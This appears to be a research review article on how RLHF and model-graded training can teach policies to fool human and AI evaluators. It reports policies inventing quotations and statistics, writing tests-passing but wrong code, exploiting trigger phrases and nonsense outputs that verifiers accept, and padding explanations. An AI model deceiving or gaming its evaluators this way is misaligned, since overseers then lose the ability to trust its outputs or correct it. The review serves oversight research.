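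### The evaluators

For the questions, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork and kept 35 after a practice round. They dropped people with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programs, they hired 20 students and kept 10, after removing some who cheated or were careless. Ordinary evaluators might therefore have been easier to mislead.

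Evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The passage was on the screen, but it was about 5,000 tokens long and would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The students could run their own tests on the code, but they couldn't paste it into ChatGPT.

Each task used 250 questions, with outputs from both the initial and the trained policy. Evaluators rated the chance that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. A rating of 50%, or "unsure", counted as a rejection.

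### Results

| Setup | False-positive rate before | After | Wrong verdicts before | After | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The policies' correctness barely improved in any of the three setups, so the rise in approval was almost entirely undeserved.

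The false-positive rates cover only questions that both policies got wrong, about 100 in each setup. If the judgements were independent, the 95% intervals for the three increases would be about 11 to 38, 10 to 37 and 5 to 32 percentage points. The increases are too large to be due to chance, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were less accurate than a coin toss. They also seem to have become worse at recognising correct answers. If half of the answers were correct both before and after training, the changes in approval and in wrong verdicts imply that the share of wrong answers evaluators accepted rose by about 22 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they accepted fell by about 10.

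The reasons evaluators gave for their verdicts help explain the increases. Both question-answering policies invented evidence, but the trained policy's was more believable. In one case, the trained policy defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The initial policy sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, which made its errors easier to spot.

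The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators found them hard to read and had to rely on tests. These programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the initial policy's wrong programs typically failed the first. On one problem, the initial policy's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests and the trained policy's passed only 32.6%. The evaluator noticed a missing condition in the first program but wrongly accepted the second after it passed three tests. This resembles the behavior the policy was rewarded for in training, which was passing two simple tests.

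Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the wrong programs automatically, with a probe that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had detected flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993, but theirs did little better than guessing on programs from the trained policy.

### Effort, individuals and the control

Reduced effort does not seem to explain why evaluators made more mistakes on the trained policy's work. On the questions, they used the full three minutes for both policies. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

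The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so it is unlikely that a few gullible people produced the overall result. Tests on the average change per person gave *p*-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The programming result is weak support because it comes from only ten people. If the test was two-sided, the 95% interval for the average student's change in programming runs from just above zero to about twice the measured value.

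For 160 of the 250 questions, people also judged outputs from the control policies trained on correctness. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false-positive rate increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. On the programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the harm, although the control's errors on the questions were also less convincing because its explanations were poor.

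### What the confidence ratings show

Wen and colleagues present their preliminary confidence results in a chart of how evaluators rated wrong outputs. On the questions, evaluators gave more wrong answers a rating of 100% after training. On the programs, most of the increase was in ratings of 75%. The researchers suggest that the students knew how hard the problems were and so hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

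The payment scheme makes these ratings hard to interpret. On the questions, evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise, whatever confidence they stated, so exaggerating cost them nothing. On the programs, pay did depend on confidence. If *q* is the chance that the evaluator's preferred verdict is right, the expected pay is:

| Confidence in the verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Expected pay | If *q* is 50% | If *q* is 75% |
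|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | 1 + 8*q* | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | 2 + 2*q* | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | 2 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Claiming 100% paid better than claiming 75% whenever *q* was above one in six. With two possible verdicts, the preferred one is always at least 50% likely, so claiming certainty always paid best on average, even for a pure guess. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a proper scoring rule, which would reward honest ratings. They wanted to discourage evaluators from choosing 50%, and they warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities.

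Students sometimes chose 75%, which they would never have done if they were only maximising their pay. A student who was 75% sure and said so gave up $3.50 on average. Perhaps they hadn't worked this out, or wanted to be honest, or disliked the risk of earning only $1. Their ratings contain some information, but nobody can tell how much the money inflated them. A calibration curve drawn from these ratings would mix the students' beliefs with their responses to the payment scheme.

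The comparison before and after training is more useful than the ratings themselves. The payment scheme was the same for both policies, and the evaluators didn't know which policy had written an output, so payment alone can't explain why they became more confident in wrong answers.

The ordinary false-positive rates depend less on the scheme, because they use only the verdict, and in both tasks evaluators earned more by choosing the verdict they thought more likely. To earn as much as possible under the programming scheme, the invented evaluator with the five-level scale would change every 90% and 70% rating to 100%. Its high-confidence false-positive rate would rise from 18% to 30% without any change in its beliefs, while its ordinary false-positive rate would stay at 30%.

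The scheme could still affect the ordinary rate by turning "unsure" answers into guesses. If the invented evaluator accepted half of the outputs it had rated 50%, its false-positive rate would rise from 37.5% before training to 62.5% after, instead of from 30% to 55%. The increase would be 25 points in both cases.

### The critique

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) published the critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in ICLR's blog track. They first reran the original code for the question task with the general reward. As in the original, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies each gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The initial policy released with the original code already chose B 88.5% of the time, which Wen's team had not known.

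If A and B are right equally often, a policy that always picks the same letter is right half the time regardless of the story, and training can then improve only its argument.

Chandna and colleagues suspect that missing information caused this behaviour. The training code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and cut versions, it judged that about 86 to 88% of the cut stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. This is only a model's estimate, and although GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories, that doesn't show how well it recognises missing information. The prompt also required the cut story to settle the answer unambiguously, but a policy can beat chance with weaker evidence.

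The reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. The task-specific reward model was also trained on examples without stories. Chandna and colleagues conclude that persuasion was the main way to earn more reward, because the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it.

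They also say that the original paper mentions neither limitation. An appendix to the paper does list the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw part of it. So readers could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

The control complicates this argument, because the question-answering policy's accuracy rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded it for correct answers. If that training used the same shortened stories, the policy could still learn something about which answers were right, perhaps from the minority of stories with enough information or from clues in the answer options.

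### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup by giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B. The new policy also reasoned before it answered, whereas the original had answered first and then explained. To find out how much the stories mattered, they ran another version with the new model and prompts, but again gave the policy a shortened story and the reward model no story.

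| Version | Stories | Model and prompts | Policy's accuracy | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cut | Old | About 52% to 50% | Yes |
| Repaired | Full | New | 49% to 72% | No |
| Partly repaired | Cut | New | Little better than chance | No |

(An appendix gives the repaired version's accuracy during training as 36% at the start and 70% at the end.)

The last two rows show that access to the full story produced most of the gain in accuracy. The reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define as reward rising while accuracy falls, had already disappeared in the version with cut stories, so the rows don't show that cutting the stories caused it. The new model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it, but the researchers didn't test these separately. Their results contradict their summary, which attributes the original reward hacking entirely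 to the missing information.

The new prompts may have mattered a lot. They describe a checker that compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified or unverified, and instruct the reward model not to trust unverified ones. Invented quotations were one of the main ways the original policy misled people, and the new rules would penalize them.

The rerun shows that RLHF can make a policy more accurate on this task, which contradicts the original finding that correctness doesn't improve. But the rerun also had no human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors became more convincing. The repaired policy still got 28% of its answers wrong, and people might have accepted those errors more or less often than the initial policy's. In the version with cut stories, accuracy stayed near chance, and the arguments could have become more persuasive without meeting the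 researchers' definition of reward hacking.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups because they had a small academic budget and each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. They expect the task-specific reward to have the same problems, because that reward model was never given the stories either.

The critics' case against the programming result is weaker. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. The critics didn't repeat the training with longer limits, and they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. Programming is therefore the setup least affected by the critique, but it has the weakest statistical support, with only ten evaluators, and its reward wasn't learned from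 human feedback.

### The reply

Wen's team replied in a statement published with another version of the critique. They said the flaws in the reward models were deliberate and called the work a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers give a known problem to study it. They still regard the deception as unintended because they had not prompted or fine-tuned the policy to deceive people, or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

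They argued that a reward model without the story is a realistic stand-in for human evaluators with little time, who can't check a long text either. They pointed to the debate studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, in which judges also couldn't read the whole story. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had help that the reward models lacked, such as verified quotations and an opposing debater.

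The reply defends cut inputs on the grounds that they are common in popular training software and that many developers, unlike the largest AI companies, can't afford to train on long texts. That may justify some cutting, but a tenth of a story is very little, and Llama 2 could have read about eight times as much. Limited supervision also doesn't explain why the policy itself should lack the information it needs to answer.

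The original paper presented its setup as a standard RLHF pipeline, in contrast to studies that use rewards designed to be exploited. That differs from describing it as a "model organism" with deliberately limited reward models. As a model organism, the experiment can still be valuable, but it provides much less evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people.

### What remains in dispute

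The policies in this experiment misled their evaluators. People accepted more wrong outputs after the policies were trained in all three setups, and most individual evaluators made more mistakes, though they didn't put in less effort. The flaws in the training code don't change any of these human judgements. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

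It is much less certain that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on their users' feedback. They doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when paid annotators give the feedback, and they think its setup probably inflated the reported increases by a lot. Their criticism seems reasonable for the question task, where the policy had little chance to gain reward by being right. But nobody has measured how much smaller the increases would be in a better setup, so the 24-point increase shouldn't be used as an estimate for RLHF in general.

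The question task is still relevant despite the missing stories, because developers do sometimes train models on tasks that the model can't yet solve and the evaluator can't properly check. The experiment may fairly represent what happens in those cases, but it is a poor guide to training in which the model has the information it needs.

### Later studies

No direct replication with human evaluators seems to have appeared. The nearest later study may be *RLHS* (2025), which tested shopping assistants. For each scenario, ten people used an assistant trained with ordinary RLHF and ten used one trained on feedback that takes later consequences into account. The researchers examined satisfaction, regret and how well the purchase served the buyer. The results bear on whether immediate approval is a good training signal, but the study didn't test whether training a model leads people to accept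 more of its wrong outputs.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) is closer in design, though it came out before the experiment by Wen and colleagues. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution to a school mathematics problem, and the solutions came from several stages of training. The training methods differed, however, and included a baseline rewarded only for correctness.

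In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). These results fit the idea that approval can reward misleading language, but they don't show that the false-positive rate rose.

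Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, calls the experiment by Wen and colleagues the closest earlier result but does not mention the critique when discussing related work. Naboulsi asked 12 openly available models 900 questions on law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. A simple preference model based only on surface features of the citations preferred the trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more sources.

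Naboulsi used no human evaluators and concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because models that had only learned to follow instructions could behave the same way. Proving the cause would require changing the reward during training, as Wen and colleagues did with their control.

A direct replication could use the repaired setup, with people judging outputs from the initial policy, the trained policy and a control. It would need more questions than the original. If the trained policy is 72% accurate, finding 100 questions that both policies get wrong would require testing at least 357, and more if the initial policy correctly answers some of the questions the trained policy gets wrong.

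## What happens when models are trained against model evaluators

Model evaluators can judge every output a policy produces during training, so researchers can track the evaluators' errors from step to step. In the usual design, one evaluator supplies the reward. At regular intervals, the researchers save a checkpoint (a copy of the policy at that stage) and have its outputs scored by both the evaluator and a more trusted source, the reference, which has no influence on training. If the reward keeps rising while the reference's scores level off or fall, the policy is probably exploiting the evaluator's mistakes.

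### Checking against an answer key

Zhou and Wang both used school mathematics problems, so the reference could be an answer key. In Zhou's main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote answers, judged them without seeing the key, and learned from its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. The judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91%, and Youden's *J* fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so its verdicts were by then almost unrelated to correctness. A frozen copy of the original judge showed a similar rise on a smaller sample, so the answers had become more convincing.

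Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer without step-by-step reasoning. The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it has less room to grow when the policy is usually right. When reasoning was allowed, the policies were right 76% to 88% of the time before training, and the gap after training was only 8.6 to 12.5 points.

The table gives Wang's results for three frozen judges from the same family, each used to train a policy with 0.5 billion parameters.

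| Judge's parameters | AUROC before training | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 45% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 0.84 | 27% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 0.89 | 16% | 47% |

Even the best judge's rate nearly tripled. Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, judges that discriminated better before training were fooled less by the end (rank correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). Tests on fixed outputs therefore had some predictive value here, but much less in other studies.

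### A panel of three models

Open-ended questions usually have no answer key, so Mahmoud and colleagues gave each question a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, and one model, the training verifier, marked its answers against the rubrics to set the reward. Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the policy's answers to 300 test questions in each subject against the same criteria.

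The researchers compared two training verifiers. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria before training. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects. (The paper's false-positive rates are shares of all criteria, not just unmet ones, so they would be higher under the definition used here.)

To find out what training was adding, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at newly credited criteria, which the training verifier marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. Their exploitation rate is the share of these that the whole panel rejects:

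exploitation rate = Σ (*w* × *new* × *rejected*) / Σ (*w* × *new*)

Here *w* is the criterion's weight, *new* is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 if not, and *rejected* is 1 if all three panel members say the answer doesn't meet it. In the worked example, training raised the number of accepted wrong outputs from 60 to 110, while accepted correct outputs stayed at 140. If no other verdicts had changed, the exploitation rate would be 100%, although only 44% of all accepted outputs are wrong.

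With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine, the rate also rose by about 25 points under the weak verifier for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger policy didn't prevent the problem.

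The exploitation rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer, so undeserved credits make up a larger share of new credits. This probably explains some of the increase, since the panel's scores levelled off under the weak verifier.

The reliability of these figures also depends on the panel's accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong verifier scored about 80 in both subjects, so it agreed with the experts about as well as they did. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected may therefore be panel errors or matters of opinion, although all three members would have to make the same error.

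The weak verifier scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and another test gives further evidence against it. This test used 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and GPT-4.1 did the grading. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier improved until about step 350 and then held roughly steady.

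The weak verifier gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the two made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They credited criteria with several parts when the answer met only some of the parts, credited points that the answer never stated, or accepted statements that were only loosely related. Models sorted the 53,447 cases and put about a third in each category.

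### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a second signal that needs no outside evaluator. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each question. Then they compute how probable those answers are under the same policy, with and without the rubric in its instructions:

self-internalization gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

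The gap is normally negative because an answer written with the rubric provided is more probable with the rubric than without it. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write that kind of answer without the rubric.

In each of the four main runs, this gap closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. The weak verifier's own scores did not show when the panel's scores peaked, because they were highest at or near the end of training. But stopping at the right time made little difference here. In the three medical runs with the weak verifier, one per policy size, the checkpoint with the highest training reward scored between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best panel score, while the checkpoint chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13% below it.

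### Judging with and without the rubric

A verifier can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the three-model panel preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of questions.

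On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and the policy's answers had grown to 2.8 times their original length.

Part of the reversal is probably due to the instructions for the judges without the rubric, who were told to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Still, a false medical claim is a real fault, and avoiding one carried little weight in the rubrics. An auditor who took gold labels from the rubric would have recorded an improvement.

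### When the reference fails too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the reference and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained policies against the smaller judges. The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference on 738 fixed outputs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

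| Training judge | Agreement on fixed outputs | Did the reference give the final policies high scores? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| The same, with rubrics written by the reference | 89.7 | No |
| 8 billion, reasons first, never saw the reference's reasoning | 86.0 | No |
| 4 billion, reasons first, learned from the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8 billion, reasons first, learned from the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

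Training against the judge with the highest agreement produced policies that scored well with that judge but not with the reference, while training against one of the judges with the lowest agreement produced policies that scored well with both. As in the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, agreement on fixed outputs was a poor predictor of the results of training.

The successes in the last two rows are only apparent. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a policy trained with a reasoning judge and found that they didn't deserve their high scores. The policy had learned to exploit a weakness in the reference, even though the reference wasn't used to train it. Revising the reference's instructions several times didn't fix this. The weakness wasn't specific to one model. On a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred one such policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90%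 of the time.

An auditor who tracked only the gap between the reward and reference scores would have seen both rise together and concluded that training was working. One warning sign was that the reference scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped, which is a good reason to read some outputs.

The judges behind this result had learned from the reference's written reasoning, so they may have learned to overlook the same flaws as well as apply the same standards. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

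Adding more judges may not help much. Zhou had three judges from different model families check the trained policy's answers, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three agreed. Averaged over three runs, this panel accepted 44% of wrong answers early in training and 65% later. Judges also tend to reject the same right answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when one judge rejected a right answer, most of the other judges also rejected it in 61% to 88% of cases, compared with 16% to 36% when the first judge accepted it.

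Stricter judging can make policies withhold answers they know. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* reports that at the judges' default threshold, training taught policies 7 to 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions. A much stricter threshold reduced this to about one, but the policies then withheld 20 to 44 answers that they knew per 100 new questions.

Zhou found that a more effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's. The false-positive rate on wrong answers was 72% when the judge was only told to recompute the answer, and 1.2% when it had to commit to one first. The remedy works only when the judge can usually solve the problem itself, so it helps least with the problems that are hardest to oversee.

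### A better verifier that failed in training

A verifier can fail even when it is given the correct answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied verifiers that compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the answer key. A program checked the answers first, and a model rechecked the ones it rejected.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for this second check. On fixed outputs, the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 steps of training a policy against this verifier, the reward rose sharply while the score from the reference, GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single symbol or a string of nonsense, which the verifier accepted.

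The best policy from that run averaged 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, barely above the 55.0% from the program alone. The original model, which had looked worse on fixed outputs, produced a policy that averaged 57.3% and showed no sign of this failure. GPT-4o was a fairly safe reference for this task because it only had to compare two answers. It also agreed closely with human annotators on 1,000 examples.

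But when Huang and colleagues tested the original model with similar meaningless answers, it accepted more than a fifth of them in several categories. They suggest their policy wasn't strong enough to discover these weaknesses. A third verifier, which gives a verdict without writing its reasoning, accepted almost none of the meaningless answers. The rewards it gave stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's throughout training.

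### Which errors do the damage

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a policy can learn to trigger an evaluator's errors matters more than how frequent the errors are. Suppose an evaluator gives a reward of 1 or 0 and makes its errors at random. A wrong output then receives an average reward equal to the false-positive rate *f*, and a correct output receives *f* + *J*. Many training methods compare several answers to the same question, so *f* cancels out and the advantage of being correct shrinks from 1 to *J*. With the invented evaluator, whose *J* is 0.40 before training, a policy would learn more slowly but in the right direction.

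Suppose the evaluator also accepts any output that contains a certain phrase, and one output in a thousand contains it. This adds at most about 0.1 percentage points to the false-positive rate, too little for an ordinary audit to detect. But an output with the phrase always earns the reward, while a correct output without it earns it only 70% of the time. Training will therefore favour including the phrase over being correct.

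One study in the survey built errors like this into a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing the trigger word "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger was an opening "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found the same pattern using a reference that no model could fool. Their model explained why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request, and a program could work out the true reasons in all 124,416 possible cases. One verifier checked whether the reasons given were sufficient but didn't penalise irrelevant ones. When the model was trained against it, the verifier's score reached 0.94, but the true score fell from 0.73 to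 0.67 because the model padded its explanations. When the model was trained on the true score instead, that score reached 0.87. All ten repeat runs showed some damage, though the amount varied.

Other imperfect verifiers in the same study, including an LLM judge, did no harm. Their scores were somewhat inaccurate, but they still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

Some policies also tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, and it reached 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. The faulty tests in MBPP raised the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points.

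This tolerance has limits. A Llama model collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards. The pattern of errors also matters. Reversing every reward in up to 15% of answer groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

A policy can improve even when its rewards contain no information. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Researchers still disagree about why, and one explanation is that the benchmark was in the model's earlier training data. Higher accuracy after training is therefore weak evidence of a good evaluator unless the study includes a control with random rewards.

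### Calibration during training

These studies mostly track verdicts, scores or average rewards. No published study seems to plot an evaluator's calibration curve at successive checkpoints of a policy trained against it, so nobody has directly shown at which confidence levels the evaluator becomes overconfident during training.

There are good reasons to expect the curve to get worse, beyond the selection effects described earlier. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model fitted to one policy's outputs becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from them, and that unlimited data from the old policy wouldn't fix this. In an artificial task, *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) found that a trained verifier was inaccurate on the outputs of a policy trained against it.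 *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, concludes that a verifier's original calibration no longer holds after such training, and that a single correction lasts only until the next round.

Wang's figures are indirect evidence that this happens. Wang recalibrated each judge's ratings before training. On 200 new problems, the 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of the small policy's answers before training and 91% after 150 steps. Over the same steps, the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%, so at most 27% of the answers the judge accepted at the end could have been correct.

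Poor calibration can also affect training. *SWE-RM* (2025) derives how a gap between a reward model's score and the true chance of success distorts each policy update, and argues that a high ECE makes training less stable. But ECE doesn't measure this effect exactly. When training compares answers to the same question, the error cancels out if the evaluator overrates them all by 10 points, but does harm if it overrates some more than others.

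The closest evidence to a calibration curve over training comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, November 2026). They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, using a much larger judge's probability that the answer was correct as the reward. They recalibrated that probability on 1,024 answers from other models and checked all 25,600 training answers against an answer key. The judge's expected calibration error (ECE) over the whole run was 0.074. In a separate run that used token probabilities from the model the judge was built from, ECE was 0.141.

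The judge's average rating stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the 100 steps, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to exploit the judge. The policy's accuracy on new problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost matching the 76.9% reached when the answer key was used as the reward. Random rewards produced no clear gain.

On problems that the policy usually got wrong, the same judge was overconfident. Its average rating was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9% to 10% during training, so the errors weren't becoming more convincing to the judge. The overconfidence seems to come from the lower base rate of correct answers on these problems, since the researchers had fitted the correction to a mix of easier and harder ones.

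This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one run of each kind, in one subject. The judge was about 15 times the size of the policy and was built by the researchers' own company. Errors can also cancel out in the average rating, and a single ECE for all 100 steps could hide a change during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor plan to release every training answer with its reward. Dividing those from the main run into ten stages would give 2,560 answers for each calibration curve.

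## What these measurements cannot show

Larger audits and better scoring rules can make an evaluator's measured error rates more precise. But some problems would remain even with unlimited data, because they concern which outputs have labels, who supplies the labels and what a rating means.

### Tasks nobody can mark

Gold labels mostly exist for work that somebody can check, such as calculations, code with tests and questions with an answer key, but false confidence is more dangerous where nobody can check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider plans to have AI agents research how to make later AI systems safe. Part of that work is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, which is a question with no answer key. They argue that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. They also point out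 that nobody can directly measure whether a skill carries over to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on that task. For the same reason, nobody can directly measure an evaluator's calibration on such a task.

Researchers study this problem with a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts supervise the model or judge its work without expert help, and the researchers then check their results against the experts' answers. The non-experts are in the position experts would be in with a stronger model, except that somebody knows the answers.

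Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and, with a five-minute limit, questions about long stories. They answered both kinds alone and with a chatbot's help.

| | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, alone | 54% | 57% |
| MMLU, with the chatbot | 80% | 75% |
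| Stories, alone | 38% | 49% |
| Stories, with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |

On MMLU, participants went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident when the chatbot helped them. The researchers combined the four participants' answers into a weighted vote. On 84 MMLU questions the vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but was right on only 81% of them. Without the answer key, nobody would have known that about 16 of those answers were wrong. Some of the overconfidence may come from multiplying the participants' probabilities together, which treats their errors as independent even though all four had used the same chatbot.

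The experiment was small, and participants saw the right answer after each question, which people supervising a stronger model could not do. The researchers also dropped one participant from each group of five because they did better than the model.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to answer MMLU questions correctly when they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. Some of the gain may have come from participants simply answering the questions they knew and trusting the chatbot on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it should help less as models improve.

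Good calibration in a sandwiching experiment is weak evidence about tasks beyond any expert. The calibration carries over only if experts judging a stronger model make the same kinds of mistake as non-experts judging a weaker one. The experiment can't test this, because it counts only errors that an expert could find. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make some errors that don't resemble human ones, and they expect training on human approval to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Bad results are more informative, because if non-experts are overconfident with a supervision method, there is little reason to trust experts using it on harder work.

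Sandwiching is still in use. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for example, non-expert users direct a model that writes software requirements documents.

To get closer to the hardest tasks, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ended. An auditor could also record evaluators' ratings of work on open problems now and score those ratings once the answers are known, but this would cover only problems that somebody eventually solves.

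*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking experts to rule out a wrong answer when they can't give the right one. A cardiologist might know that a patient's illness isn't a heart condition without knowing what it is. If a question has four options and the expert rules out one of the wrong ones at random, a wrong answer will match it one time in three. Suppose an evaluator rates a set of answers 90% likely to be correct. If 10% of the set matches a ruled-out option, about 30% of the set is wrong. This gives a point on the calibration curve without requiring anyone to know the right answers. However, the method requires a list of options, which a proof or a safety argument doesn't have.

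### Calibration without new labels

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that no procedure can guarantee calibration on a new task without new labels or further assumptions. In their proof, all outputs on the new task have the same rating and are indistinguishable to the procedure. Either 25% or 75% of them could be correct. The procedure receives the same data in both cases, so it must report the same probability, *q*. Its calibration error is |*q* − 0.25| in the first case and |*q* − 0.75| in the second. Reporting 50% makes both errors 0.25, and any other report makes one of them larger.

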